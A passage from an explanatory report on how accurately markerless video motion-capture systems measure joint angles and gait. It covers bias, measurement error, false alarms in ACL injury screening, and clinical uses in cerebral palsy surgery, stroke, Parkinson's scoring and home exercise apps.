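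Repeating the test reduces only random error. If the clinic averages four squats and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the result falls from 3 degrees to 1.5. Without bias, the chance of flagging someone at 12 degrees rises from 75% to 91%. But with a bias of minus 5, it falls from 16% to 2%, because the average is likely to be closer to the wrong value of 7. The four readings would also agree well, which could make the physiotherapist more confident in a wrong result. To detect the bias, the clinic needs a different method, such as a marker-based measurement.

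The clinic could also treat readings near the 10-degree cut-off as uncertain. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 degrees and no bias, a single reading between about 4 and 16 degrees could come from a true angle on either side of the cut-off. A large share of patients may fall in that range, so it is tempting to label them simply high or low, but the label would often be unjustified.

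*The relative age effect among Malaysian university athletes* (2026) describes Holomotion, a commercial marker-free system that gives people risk scores from 0 to 100 and labels the scores low (up to 15), medium (16 to 55) or high (56 and above). A difference of one point can change the label from medium to high, while a coach who sees only the label cannot tell a score of 56 from one of 95.

### A bias confined to one group

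Suppose the clinic's supplier tests the system on 1,000 people. For 900 of them it has no bias, but for the other 100, who have a different body shape, it reads 5 degrees too low. The random error is 3 degrees for everyone.

Among people whose true angle is 12 degrees, the clinic flags 75% of the larger group and 16% of the smaller one. The average errors across all 1,000 people give little sign of this gap. The average bias is only minus 0.5 degrees, and the root-mean-square error is 3.4 degrees, compared with 3.0 if nobody had a bias. The gap is also not visible in the overall share flagged at 12 degrees, which is 69% if the two groups have the same share of people at that angle.

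Opposite biases can cancel out in the average. If the system reads 5 degrees too high for half the people and 5 degrees too low for the other half, the average bias is zero. The root-mean-square error would rise to 5.8 degrees, but it would not show that the error depends on who the person is.

A 5-degree bias in one group is realistic. In the drop-jump study by Neufeld and colleagues, the Kinect measured the knee angle about 5 degrees lower than the marker-based system did, but only in people with a BMI above 30. A typical validation study has 17 participants, so it would include only one or two people from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, too few to reveal such a bias.

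Medical measurements that don't involve AI have had similar problems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research showing that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, more often missed low oxygen in Black patients. They also cite a study in which race-based equations for interpreting breathing tests changed the treatment recommended to patients.

### Comparing a patient with a norm or with an earlier visit

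A constant offset doesn't affect the measured change between visits, but it can put a patient on the wrong side of a treatment cut-off. If the clinic's system always reads 5 degrees too high, a patient who improves from 12 degrees to 8 gets readings of 17 and 13. The measured improvement of 4 degrees is correct, but the second reading is still above the cut-off of 10, so the patient appears to still need treatment.

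The same problem arises when clinics compare patients with published norms. *A comparison of lower body gait kinematics and kinetics* concludes that Theia3D's measurements are not interchangeable with marker-based ones. A clinic that compares video readings with norms from a marker-based laboratory could mistake a difference between the systems for an abnormality in the patient. Norms recorded with the same video system would solve this only for patients whose video readings differ from marker-based ones by the same amount as the norm group's.

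The offset cancels between visits only if it stays the same. It may change if the clinic moves a camera, the patient wears different clothes or the supplier updates the software.

Random error does not cancel. Each visit has its own error, so the difference between two visits varies more than a single reading. Researchers describe the variation in one person's repeated measurements by the standard error of measurement (SEM), and use it to calculate the minimal detectable change:

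minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The √2 accounts for the two independent errors, of the same typical size, in the difference. The 1.96 sets the limit so that random error alone would exceed it only 5% of the time. With a standard error of 2 degrees, the minimal detectable change is about 5.5 degrees. If a patient's reading improves by 4 degrees, the clinician cannot be confident that the knee has changed.

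A true change of exactly 5.5 degrees would go undetected about half the time, because random error is as likely to push the observed change below the limit as above it. The true change would have to be about 7.9 degrees to have an 80% chance of being detected.

*Between day reliability of kinematic variables using markerless motion capture* (2025) shows how much the minimal detectable change can vary within one system. Nineteen recreational athletes performed single-leg squats and landings in front of eight cameras, in two sessions a week apart, and Theia3D calculated the joint angles. For the angle that shows whether the knee collapses inward, the minimal detectable change was 9.7 degrees on the right and 5.8 on the left during the squat, but only 1.5 degrees when the left foot first touched the ground in a forward landing. A clinic therefore needs a figure for the movement it records, because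 a single figure for the whole system would be misleading.

These results are averages of five attempts, so a clinic that films one squat should expect more variation. Some of the variation comes from the athletes, who do not squat exactly the same way each week. The researchers treated a standard error below 5 degrees as acceptable, but by the formula, an error just under 5 degrees gives a minimal detectable change of almost 14 degrees, so a measurement that meets their standard could still miss a large improvement.

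### Rare conditions and false alarms

When few people have a condition, most of the people a test flags may be healthy, even if the test is fairly good. *Accuracy and Validity of 3D Markerless Motion Capture Compared to Marker-Based Systems* (2026) puts the rate of injuries to the anterior cruciate ligament, one of the main ligaments in the knee, at about 3% of athletes per season, or about 30 in every 1,000.

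Suppose, unrealistically, that the knees of all 30 move inward by 12 degrees and those of the other 970 by 8 degrees. The next table shows the results with the clinic's cut-off of 10 degrees and a random error of 3 degrees.

| Bias | Flagged and later injured | Flagged but not injured | Injured but not flagged | Share of flagged athletes who are injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 245 | 8 | 8% |
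| −5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 25 | 33% |
| +5 degrees | 30 | 816 | 0 | 4% |

Without bias, the clinic flags about three quarters of the 30 athletes in 1,000 who will be injured, but 11 out of every 12 flags are false alarms. If 300 of the 1,000 were going to be injured, about 56% of the flags would be correct. A test that works well in a specialist clinic, where many patients have the condition, can therefore produce mostly false alarms when a club or employer uses it to screen everyone.

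With a bias of minus 5, a third of the flagged athletes are later injured, the highest share in the table, but the clinic misses 25 of the 30 injuries. The share of correct flags is therefore a poor measure on its own. Real athletes' angles vary within each group, so a real test would separate the groups less cleanly than this example does.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens next. Sending 245 extra athletes to a short exercise class may do little harm, but keeping them all out of competition would be hard to justify.

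### What the public record shows

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the largest press investigation of harm from AI medical devices, describes cases involving a navigation system for sinus surgery, heart monitors and ultrasound software, but none involving motion capture. Reporters examined safety and legal records and found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the agency's list of AI devices. At least 115 of the reports mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail and cannot by themselves establish blame.

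In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. Two types of product, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose app, accounted for 594 of them. The reports covered 20 of the FDA's product codes, which identify types of device. They did not include LXJ, the code for DARI Health, a marker-free system that the FDA cleared in March 2019, according to Innolitics' *K180880 · Scientific Analytics, Inc*. Either nobody reported a problem with such a system or the sample left such systems out.

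The nearest regulatory case concerns a hardware fault. FDAnews' *Motion Capture Company Failed to Report Camera Fix, FDA Says* reports that a customer complained in 2015 that two Motion Analysis cameras had malfunctioned. The FDA later criticised the company for not reporting a change it had made to a camera to reduce a health risk. The article does not suggest that a patient received a wrong measurement.

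The nearest court case is about consent. *Man Says Doctor Implanted Data-Collecting Smart Knee Without His Consent* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that a California man was suing his doctor and two medical technology companies. He alleges that nobody told him his replacement knee contained sensors that could record his movement.

### Why a wrong score may leave no trace

US rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Three months of unnecessary exercises, or a slower recovery than the patient could have had, would rarely meet that standard. As part of replacing its older databases, the FDA said in March 2026 that it would move device reports from MAUDE to a new system by the end of May. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch does not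 change what companies must submit, so an easier search will not reveal cases that nobody had to report.

Bias in one group is especially hard to see in individual reports. If the clinic flags one person whose true angle is 8 degrees, random error could be the cause. Only comparing the system's readings with a reference measurement in many people would show that it reads 5 degrees too high for everyone with a similar build. Babic and colleagues make the same argument about AI devices in general, and found that the reports are too incomplete to help much, with none of the 943 recording where the event happened.

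The patient and clinician usually have no second measurement for comparison, and they may not even see the joint angle. Bird and colleagues describe the overall scores from DARI, the system they used, as "black box" results because the company does not disclose how it calculates them. If a score looks odd, a coach cannot easily trace it to an error in the system's estimate of the hip's position.

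The outcome seldom reveals the mistake either. In the screening example, 245 of the 267 athletes whom the clinic flagged would have stayed uninjured anyway. If all 267 did preventive exercises, the clinic could easily credit the exercises. The eight injured athletes whom it failed to flag would probably seem unlucky. Two patients in the Reuters investigation suffered strokes after sinus surgery and sued, alleging that AI in the navigation system had contributed. The company they are suing denies the allegations, but the patients had a sudden injury and an operation to connect it to, unlike someone whose walking deteriorates over two years.

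Harm could go unrecorded for these reasons, but they are not evidence that it has happened. Clinicians may be ignoring implausible readings or reaching the same decision from a physical examination. Even harmful advice that a clinician does not catch may have no measurable effect on patients as a group. After reviewers found the harmful recommendations in Kenya, a randomized trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the intervention.

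## Could the errors lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment?

The clearest risk is in planning surgery for children with cerebral palsy, because one common operation depends partly on hip rotation, which Theia3D barely registers. After a stroke or spinal cord injury, and in Parkinson's disease, measurements mostly guide therapy or medication, which clinicians can change if a reading turns out to be wrong. Some systems also output a severity score or a diagnosis, which can be wrong even when the joint angles are right.

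### Surgery in cerebral palsy

Cerebral palsy, a group of movement disorders caused by injury to the developing brain, affects about 1 in 500 children. According to *Can on-line gait training improve clinical practice?*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence prefers surgeons to have a laboratory gait analysis before they operate to improve a child's walking. Staff compare the child's joint angles with those of children who walk typically, and the differences help surgeons choose a procedure. For example, if the knee bends too little as the leg swings forward, surgeons may reattach a thigh muscle in a different place. If the hip does not straighten, they may lengthen a muscle at the front of it.

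Rotation matters most for an operation called femoral derotation osteotomy. Many children with cerebral palsy walk with their thighs turned inward, often because the thigh bone is twisted too much, and they trip over their own feet or rub their knees together. The surgeon cuts the bone, turns the lower part outward and fixes it in place. Gresits, Vezér and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of femoral derotation osteotomy on gait in ambulatory children*, pooled earlier studies and found that hip rotation improved by about 14 degrees on average in the first two years. They cite 7.9 degrees as the smallest change that matters clinically. The operation requires a general anaesthetic and a long recovery, and sometimes the bone fails to heal or the surgeon turns it too far.

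*Personalized musculoskeletal modeling for gait analysis and decision-making in femoral derotational osteotomy* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 15 degrees of inward hip rotation during walking as a sign that a patient may be suitable for this surgery. A useful measurement therefore has to distinguish a hip that turns inward by 15 or 20 degrees from a normal one.

Two studies compared Theia3D with markers in children with cerebral palsy. Costa, Veloso and Joao, in *Comparison of Marker-based and Markerless motion capture systems to assess gait kinematics*, recorded 15 children. Wishaupt, Schallig and colleagues (2024), in *The applicability of markerless motion capture for clinical gait analysis in children*, recorded 30, along with 15 typically developing children. The table gives the differences between the two systems in degrees, as root-mean-square differences in the first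 column and mean absolute differences in the other two.

| Angle | Costa, 15 children | Wishaupt, average of 30 children | Wishaupt, child with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee, side view | 5.0 | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| Ankle, side view | 6.0 | 6.5 | 32.7 |
| Hip, side view | 10.7 | 8.9 | 23.2 |
| Pelvic tilt | 11.2 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Hip rotation | 16.2 | 12.7 | 45.3 |

Costa and colleagues found side-view differences of under 6 degrees only at the knee and ankle, although they give that figure for side-view differences in general in their summary. Knee and ankle rotation also differed by more than 10 degrees.

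As in other studies of Theia3D, most of the difference in hip bending and pelvic tilt is a constant offset. In Costa and colleagues' study, the systems disagreed by about 10 degrees on both even when the children stood still. When Wishaupt and colleagues compared each child with norms from the same system, the average difference in pelvic tilt disappeared, but the software still missed much of the variation between children. Pelvic tilt had a standard deviation of 8.6 degrees with markers and 3.5 with Theia3D, so a child whose pelvis tips unusually far could appear normal in Theia3D.

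An offset explains much less of the difference in hip rotation, which was about 5 degrees when the children stood still and 16 when they walked. Wishaupt and colleagues found that Theia3D recorded hardly any hip rotation in any child. Its readings had a standard deviation of 4.1 degrees, compared with 13.2 for the markers. If readings follow a bell curve centred near zero with that standard deviation, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would exceed 15 degrees. A surgeon who relied on these readings would probably overlook children who might benefit from the operation. The software might also show little of the improvement after surgery.

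*A comparison of lower body gait kinematics and kinetics* shows how differences between motion capture systems could change the interpretation of individual patients' results. The researchers recorded 34 patients, about 30% with cerebral palsy, and compared them with norms from 12 healthy people, using separate norms for each system. Hip and knee rotation differed by about 9 degrees between the two systems, and the systems' rotation measurements hardly correlated. The two systems led to different interpretations of hip or knee rotation in all but three patients.

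One of these patients was a 15-year-old with an inherited nerve disorder who could not lift the left foot properly. The markers and the ordinary video both showed the left thigh turning far outward, which helped the foot clear the floor, but Theia3D measured a slight inward rotation. Qualisys, a motion capture company, lent the video cameras and employs one of the researchers, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain this unfavourable result.

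Markers are a poor reference for rotation, and neither this study nor the two in cerebral palsy measured the bones directly. Wishaupt and colleagues think the marker readings may be more accurate because they better match what clinicians see in these children, but they acknowledge they have no hard evidence.

Yoo and colleagues show that the choice of skeleton model can also change the result. They analysed marker recordings of 254 legs twice, first with a standard skeleton and then with one adjusted to the bone twist measured on each patient's CT scan. Switching skeletons moved 51 legs (20%) across the 15-degree cut-off. The same error could occur in marker-free systems that fit a standard skeleton.

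Surgeons operated on 92 of the legs. All 50 legs that exceeded the cut-off with the personalised skeleton had a good result, compared with 6 of the other 42. With the standard skeleton, 30 of the 34 legs above the cut-off had a good result, compared with 10 of the 58 below it. These results probably exaggerate the value of the measurement, because a good result required inward rotation to fall by more than 15 degrees, which is harder to achieve in a leg that starts with less.

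The same figures show that surgeons do not always follow the gait analysis. They operated on 92 legs, 58 of which were below the cut-off in the standard analysis, and did not operate on 46 legs that were above it. They also considered CT scans, physical examinations and their own experience, any of which could expose a misleading video measurement.

The benefit of gait analysis is also uncertain. Schwartz, Ries and colleagues (2024) write in *Demonstrating the utility of Instrumented Gait Analysis in the treatment of children* that nobody had shown it to improve patients' outcomes, although their own models predicted treatment results better with gait data than without. *Estimating the effect size of surgery to improve walking in children* adds that recommendations vary because few standard protocols exist for interpreting the data. Measuring angles more accurately would not remove that variation.

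Wishaupt and colleagues advise against marker-free capture for clinical questions about pelvic tilt or hip rotation. They also advise against it for children with bony deformities, because an examiner placing markers can feel for the bones. They consider it suitable for questions about the knee and ankle in the side and front views. Ankle results still need careful interpretation, because Theia3D showed the foot pointing further downward than the markers did. Theia3D tracks the toes separately from the rest of the foot, so it may be more accurate than a one-piece foot model when a child's foot bends in the middle. Alderink and Õunpuu report that in Wren and colleagues' study, the systems disagreed more when patients had foot deformities, wore braces or used walking aids.

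### Stroke and spinal cord injury

Therapists use gait measurements to choose exercises and braces for people who have had a stroke or spinal cord injury, and to check whether their walking is improving. A single wrong reading does less harm in this setting than it would before surgery, but repeated errors could keep a patient on a treatment that isn't working.

The evidence for stroke is limited. *Comparison of markerless and marker-based motion capture of gait kinematics*, a series of case studies in cerebral palsy and chronic stroke, found that most differences between Theia3D and markers fell within the measurement error that clinicians already accept. In *Comparing the Accuracy of Markerless Motion Analysis and Optoelectronic System*, Molteni and Andreoni (2025) tested OpenPose on 20 people. Some were healthy, and others had weakness in both legs or on one side of the body, as often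 happens after a stroke. The average error was 1.6 steps per minute for step rate and 0.16 metres per second for walking speed. For someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second, the speed error is a fifth of their speed, enough to hide a real improvement or suggest a false one.

Some tracking failures also need an operator to correct them. *A graphical user interface for editing keypoints from human pose estimation algorithms* presents a program for correcting keypoints by hand. The paper uses recordings of 23 people with chronic stroke in which hidden limbs and faulty tracking had affected the results. A busy clinic may not have time for such corrections.

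For spinal cord injury, the largest study is *3D pose estimation for scalable remote gait kinematics assessment* (Natraj, Messmer and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). The researchers filmed 225 people with one camera at a Swiss rehabilitation centre and compared five networks with marker-based measurements. The best network, VideoPose3D, misplaced joints by 91 mm on average, even after the researchers rotated and rescaled each skeleton to fit the markers as closely as possible.

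They report that this error is 3.6 times as large as in healthy people, but differences between the recordings may explain more of that gap than the injury does. The healthy recordings came from two public datasets. The error was 11.5 mm in Human3.6M, which developers often use to train such networks, and 91 mm in the other, which is about as large as the error in the patients.

The hip and knee curves followed the marker-based ones fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.88, but correlations do not measure the error in degrees. The researchers had also used software to group similar walking cycles and discard unusual ones, mainly because many recordings were badly timed. This could have removed some of the patients whose walking was most abnormal. The toe keypoints were too unreliable for measuring the ankle, so the method cannot show whether a patient's foot drops as the leg swings.

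### Severity scores in Parkinson's disease

Neurologists rate the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease on part III of a standard scale, the MDS-UPDRS. For gait, the patient walks away from the examiner and back, and the examiner gives a score from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe). Neurologists often adjust treatment based on these assessments, so a wrong score could lead to too much or too little medication.

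In *A Clinically Interpretable Computer-Vision Based Method for Quantifying Gait in Parkinson’s Disease*, Rupprechter, Morinan and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could estimate the gait score from 729 phone and tablet videos. Thirteen assessors had recorded the videos during routine examinations at five sites. OpenPose located the keypoints, and a second program estimated the score from six features, including step rate and arm swing. Several of the researchers worked for Machine Medicine Technologies, which developed the recording app.

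Averaged over the four score levels in the videos (0 to 3), the software matched the clinician's score 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It came within one point in 95% of videos, but the narrow range and the smaller number of high scores made this easier. A program that gave every patient a 1 would be within one point for everyone except those who scored 3. When the task was only to judge whether a patient's gait was abnormal, the software correctly identified 73% of abnormal cases and 68% of normal ones.

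Clinicians may have made some of the apparent errors. A senior neurologist rated 15 of the videos again without seeing the earlier scores, and agreed with the original clinician on nine and with the software on five. The researchers had deliberately included five videos with large disagreements, so these rates are not typical. In 126 tests of the drug levodopa, five of the six features changed significantly after patients took it. The software might therefore help track one patient's response to medication, even though its scores are coarse.

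Software has agreed well with clinicians on other symptoms. *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson’s Disease* describes a study of 628 patients in which the intraclass correlation for slowness of movement was 0.74. *From phenotype to biology* cites a study of 2,610 videos of 149 patients that found good to excellent agreement on most items of the movement examination. But video cannot cover the whole examination, because an examiner has to move the patient's limbs to assess stiffness. The remote assessments in *Multimodal Remote Digital Phenotyping for Detecting and Tracking Early Parkinsonian Change* omitted stiffness and balance, which account for 24 of the examination's 132 points.

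### Learning one clinician's habits

A model trained on one clinician's ratings also learns that clinician's habits. Suppose most neurologists would call 40 of 100 patients' gaits slightly abnormal, but the clinician rating the training videos is lenient and calls 20 of those 40 normal. A model that copied this clinician perfectly would score 100% when tested against the same clinician's ratings, but it would miss half of the 40 patients.

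*Vision-based Estimation of MDS-UPDRS Gait Scores for Assessing Parkinson's Disease Motor Severity* (2020) describes an early system that used examinations of 30 patients. Rupprechter and colleagues point out that a single clinician rated all the examinations, and that the system's 81% accuracy may not carry over to other patients and raters. Their own accuracy of 50%, with 13 assessors and far more patients, may be a more realistic estimate for a clinic.

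Using more raters evens out individual habits, but if each video has only one rating, researchers cannot tell a software error from a clinician's error. In *Interpretable and granular video-based quantification of motor characteristics from the finger-tapping test*, 3,699 videos had a single rating and only a minority had between two and seven. Several independent ratings of the same video would show how often clinicians agree, which is the fairest standard for the software, but would not reveal a mistake they all share.

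### Detecting cerebral palsy in infants

Babies' spontaneous whole-body movements, called "general movements", can reveal a high risk of cerebral palsy long before a child would normally walk. A trained assessor watches a video of the baby lying awake on its back and judges whether the movements are varied and fluent. At about three to five months, healthy babies also make small, continuous movements of the neck, trunk and limbs, and their absence is a strong warning sign. A false negative may delay therapy that could have started early, and a false positive may worry parents needlessly for months.

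Software could make this assessment available to more families, but it first has to find the baby's joints. *Automatic pose estimation in newborn infants* (Sotoodeh, Ossmy and colleagues, 2026) tested six pose estimation programs on 22 phone videos that parents took of eight newborns at home. A researcher marked the joints by hand in 2,640 frames.

RTMPose was the most accurate, with an average precision of 55 out of 100, compared with about 79 on COCO's photographs. MediaPipe scored 20 and OpenPose 16, though both are still popular in infant research. Most programs found the body in nearly every frame, but no program scored above 4 when only very close matches to the hand-marked joints counted. The hips were the hardest joints to find.

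Recording conditions greatly affected accuracy. RTMPose's average keypoint similarity was 0.80 when babies wore a vest but 0.62 in an ordinary onesie, which was sometimes loose and offered little contrast with the grey background. OpenPose detected almost nothing when the camera filmed from the baby's head end. Some programs labelled a shadow as a limb or a second person. A trained assessor had picked the two most suitable minutes of each video, so unselected recordings might give worse results.

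Sotoodeh and colleagues did not test whether the programs could detect cerebral palsy. None of the eight babies had a medical condition, and all were eight weeks old or younger, an age when most babies do not yet show the small movements that matter at three months. But those movements would be hard to measure with keypoints this inaccurate. Jitter could look like the movements in a baby who makes none, and smoothing it could erase them in a healthy baby.

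### When software outputs a diagnosis

A clinician can check a reported knee angle by looking at the patient's knee. A diagnosis from software is harder to check, because the model may rely on any difference between the patients and the healthy people in its training data, such as the clinic, the camera or body build.

WearGait-PD, a public collection of walking recordings from body-worn sensors, a pressure-sensitive walkway and video, shows how this can happen. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) explains that one of the collection's three sites recorded only people with Parkinson's disease, another recorded only healthy people, and only the Seattle site recorded both. *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* (2026) used recordings of 178 people from this collection, 120 of them from the two single-group sites. A model could classify all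 120 correctly by identifying the site, without using any information about how people walked. If it then classified everyone in Seattle as healthy, it would be right about 30 of the 58 people there, for an overall accuracy of 84%.

Testing the model on people who were not in its training data, the usual guard against inflated results, does not help here because those people come from the same sites, and the site still predicts the diagnosis. Testing the model only on people from Seattle would be fairer.

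Natraj and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. Their best model distinguished people with spinal cord injury from healthy people with 96.5% accuracy, but it did not rate the injury's severity. All the patients came from the Swiss centre, while the 11 healthy people came from the two public datasets, which used different cameras and rooms. The healthy people were also younger, averaging 30 years old compared with 46. The model may have learned to recognise spinal cord injury, but it could also have reached high accuracy by detecting differences in the recordings or in age.

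The data for the early Parkinson's system included only one patient with a normal gait score, so its developers added 20 healthy people from a separate public database. They argue that this should not bias the results because the model received only body poses, which they had centred and normalised. Using only poses removes the background and clothing, but differences in camera angle or keypoint jitter between the two datasets could remain.

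Training on imitated gaits causes a different problem, because real patients may walk differently. In *Classifying simulated gait impairments using privacy-preserving explainable artificial intelligence*, 27 able-bodied physiotherapy students and staff acted out six abnormal gaits and also walked normally. Each person supplied every type of gait, so the model could not identify a gait by recognising the person or place.

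Larger datasets should help. CARE-PD combines nine groups of participants from different clinics and laboratories, and four of those groups have gait severity scores, covering 2,950 walks. But if one clinic sees mostly severe cases and another mostly mild ones, a model can still predict the score from signs of which clinic a recording came from.

### Is a modest tool better than none?

Supporters of these systems can reply that many patients never see a specialist. *Advances in integrated surgical and rehabilitation treatment for cerebral palsy* reports that high costs and a shortage of trained staff limit the use of gait analysis. Chakraborty, Trushenski and colleagues (2026), in *PARQ*, make a similar point about clinicians trained to rate Parkinson's disease. Rupprechter and colleagues suggest that their software could provide a first rating at home when no trained clinician is available.

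This argument is strongest when the software decides who gets a specialist's attention first. Suppose 1,000 people send in videos, 100 of them have an abnormal gait, and a specialist has time to see 100 people. If the software performs as well as Rupprechter and colleagues', it flags 73 of the people with an abnormal gait and 288 of the others. A specialist who saw 100 of the flagged people would find about 20 with an abnormal gait, compared with 10 if the clinic chose people at random. (The real figures could be worse, because the researchers tested the software only on people who already had a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease.)

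The software would miss 27 people. They would lose little if nobody would have examined them anyway, provided they do not take the result as proof that they are well. But if the clinic previously examined everyone and began using the software to turn people away, those 27 would lose an examination that might have found their problem.

The case also depends on what the software measures. Rode and colleagues found average knee errors of 9 to 22 degrees for single-camera programs measuring in the image plane, and judged some about as accurate as a visual assessment. Such a program could be useful for a patient at home with nobody to watch them, but would add little for a therapist already in the room. If a clinic has no marker laboratory, a good multi-camera system can give it information about walking speed or knee bending that it would otherwise lack.

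A poor measurement of hip rotation before surgery may be worse than none. A surgeon without a gait laboratory can still examine the child and order a CT scan. If the surgeon ignores those findings because of software that reports near-normal rotation for almost everyone, the child may miss an operation that would have helped.

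## Can video guide rehabilitation or show who is likely to be injured?

Video can count repetitions and follow the general pattern of a squat or lunge, but it often gets joint angles wrong. It is even less reliable at measuring the inward angle of the knee on landing, which many injury screens use. Even when laboratories measure that angle with markers, it has not reliably predicted who will tear a knee ligament.

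### How an exercise app works

Hinge Health, Sword Health and Kaia Health sell programmes that guide people with back or joint pain through exercises at home. In a camera-based programme, a phone or tablet measures the patient's joint angles during the exercise.

An app can count squats using two knee-angle thresholds. For example, it might register the start of a squat when the knee bends past 60 degrees and count it when the knee straightens to less than 30. The gap between the thresholds stops keypoint jitter from adding extra squats. Counting tolerates large errors because someone who bends from 5 degrees to 90 and back crosses both thresholds even if every reading is 15 degrees too low.

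To judge form, the app can compare angles with fixed limits, such as a maximum forward lean of the trunk, or use a neural network trained on examples physiotherapists have labelled as good or poor. It can then use the repetition count, form score, range of motion and pain rating to decide when the patient should move on to a harder exercise, or send this information to a therapist, who decides. Fixed limits and range-of-motion targets require accurate angle measurements.

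Liu, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of lower extremity squat, lunge, and hip hinge kinematics*, tested three movements common in exercise programmes. Fourteen healthy, active young adults did deep squats, backward lunges and hip hinges, in which a person bends forward at the hips with a flat back. Two iPads filmed them from the front, 45 degrees to either side, while 17 infrared cameras tracked markers. Uplift Labs software calculated joint angles from the iPad video.

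The table gives the average root-mean-square error in degrees. The last column shows how closely the two systems' curves matched in shape, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Movement of the joint | Hip hinge | Lunge | Squat | Match in shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip bending | 15.1 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Knee bending | 7.7 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Ankle bending | 25.7 | 22.2 | 21.5 | 0.45–0.97 |
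| Knee moving inward or outward | 6.4 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 0.37–0.43 |

The hip and knee bending curves rose and fell together, which is what an app needs to count repetitions. But the angles differed too much to judge whether someone had squatted to a set depth. The curves for sideways knee movement, which covers only a small range, hardly matched.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the hip angle was defined. The iPad system had no keypoints that could show the pelvis tipping forward, so it measured the angle between the thigh and the trunk. A patient who bends the hip by 80 degrees and rounds the back by 15 could therefore get a reading of about 95. This matters in rehabilitation because people with a stiff hip often bend the back instead, and the app would count this as hip movement. Liu and colleagues also aligned the two recordings at the moment of greatest hip bending, and any mismatch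 in timing would have inflated the errors. They consider the system useful for showing overall movement patterns but prefer markers for exact angles.

These results show how hard the exercises are to measure with two tablets, but not how accurate the camera systems of Hinge Health, Sword Health or Kaia Health are, because each company uses its own software and many home users have only one camera.

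### When the range of motion is wrong

Suppose an app for patients recovering from knee surgery moves them from supported squats to lunges once the knee bends to 90 degrees (a target invented for this example). If the software reads 8 degrees too low, a patient who reaches 95 degrees is measured at 87 and stays on the easier exercise, and may lose some weeks of progress. If it reads 8 degrees too high, a patient who reaches only 84 is measured at 92 and starts lunges, which may load a knee that is not ready, although pain or swelling would often give a warning before serious harm.

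With random error, whether the app advances the patient also depends on how it uses the readings. Suppose the software has no bias, its random error has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a patient bends the knee to exactly 84 degrees ten times. Each reading has a 12% chance of reaching 90 degrees. If the app uses the highest of the ten readings, the chance that it advances the patient is 71%, because the highest reading usually has a large upward error. If it uses the average of all ten, the chance is almost zero.

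A very cautious rule can fail patients who meet the target. If the app requires three consecutive readings of at least 90, a patient who truly reaches 92 each time has a 28% chance of passing on the first three attempts.

Measurements of progress over several weeks are just as uncertain. *Reliability and validity of lower extremity and trunk kinematics* (Yoma, Llurda-Almuzara and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of marker-free systems in healthy adults. The standard error of measurement for knee bending in squats ranged from 2.2 to 8.3 degrees. The minimal detectable change, the smallest change that can be distinguished from measurement error, is therefore about 6 degrees with the most repeatable system and 23 with the least. For the hip, it ranges from about 11 to 29 degrees.

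### Does less pain mean the camera works?

A company can show that its programme reduces pain without showing that its camera measures anything correctly. In a typical trial, researchers would randomly assign people to the app or usual care and compare their pain after a few months. The app group gets exercises, reminders, advice and perhaps messages from a coach, as well as feedback from the camera, and any of these could explain a greater fall in pain. Patients might have improved just as much with a printed exercise sheet and a weekly phone call.

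To isolate the effect of the camera feedback, researchers would have to give everyone the same programme and turn the feedback on for only half of them. A benefit in that trial would not prove that the angles are accurate, because people may exercise more carefully when they know they are being watched. Researchers would have to test accuracy separately, by comparing the angles with a reference measurement while patients do the app's exercises at home.

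The version of the product that a company tested also matters. If trial patients wore motion sensors and the company later replaced the sensors with a camera, the pain results may still apply to the exercises and coaching, but they provide no evidence about the camera.

A precise camera does not make a rehabilitation programme effective. It could measure a patient's joint angles to within a degree during every squat, even if squats are the wrong exercise for that patient.

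### Knee valgus and landing tests

Sports clinics use video more ambitiously, to estimate who is likely to be injured. They look most at knee valgus, also called knee abduction, in which the knee moves inward. *Biomechanical Measures of Neuromuscular Control and Valgus Loading of the Knee* (Hewett, Myer and colleagues, 2005) defines valgus during movement as the lower end of the thigh bone moving towards the midline of the body and the lower end of the shin moving away from it.

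Valgus matters because of the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), which stops the shin from sliding forward and twisting under the thigh. Most ACL tears happen without a blow to the knee, when a player lands, brakes or changes direction. The tear typically occurs within 50 milliseconds of the foot touching the ground, with the knee almost straight and moving inward (Cronström, Creaby and Ageberg, 2020, *Do knee abduction kinematics and kinetics predict future anterior cruciate ligament injury*). In experiments on cadaver knees, forces that push the knee inward strain the ligament.

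Clinicians watch how athletes' knees move when they land in a drop jump to find athletes who need training to prevent injury. After ACL surgery, the test can also help decide whether someone is ready to return to sport, which carries a high risk of another tear. Krosshaug, Steffen and colleagues (2016), in *The Vertical Drop Jump Is a Poor Screening Test for ACL Injuries*, followed elite players with and without an earlier ACL tear. Of the 67 who had already torn an ACL, 12 (18%) had a new tear without a direct blow, compared with 30 (5%) of the 643 with no earlier tear. Eight of the 12 repeat injuries were in the other knee.

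### How well video measures a landing

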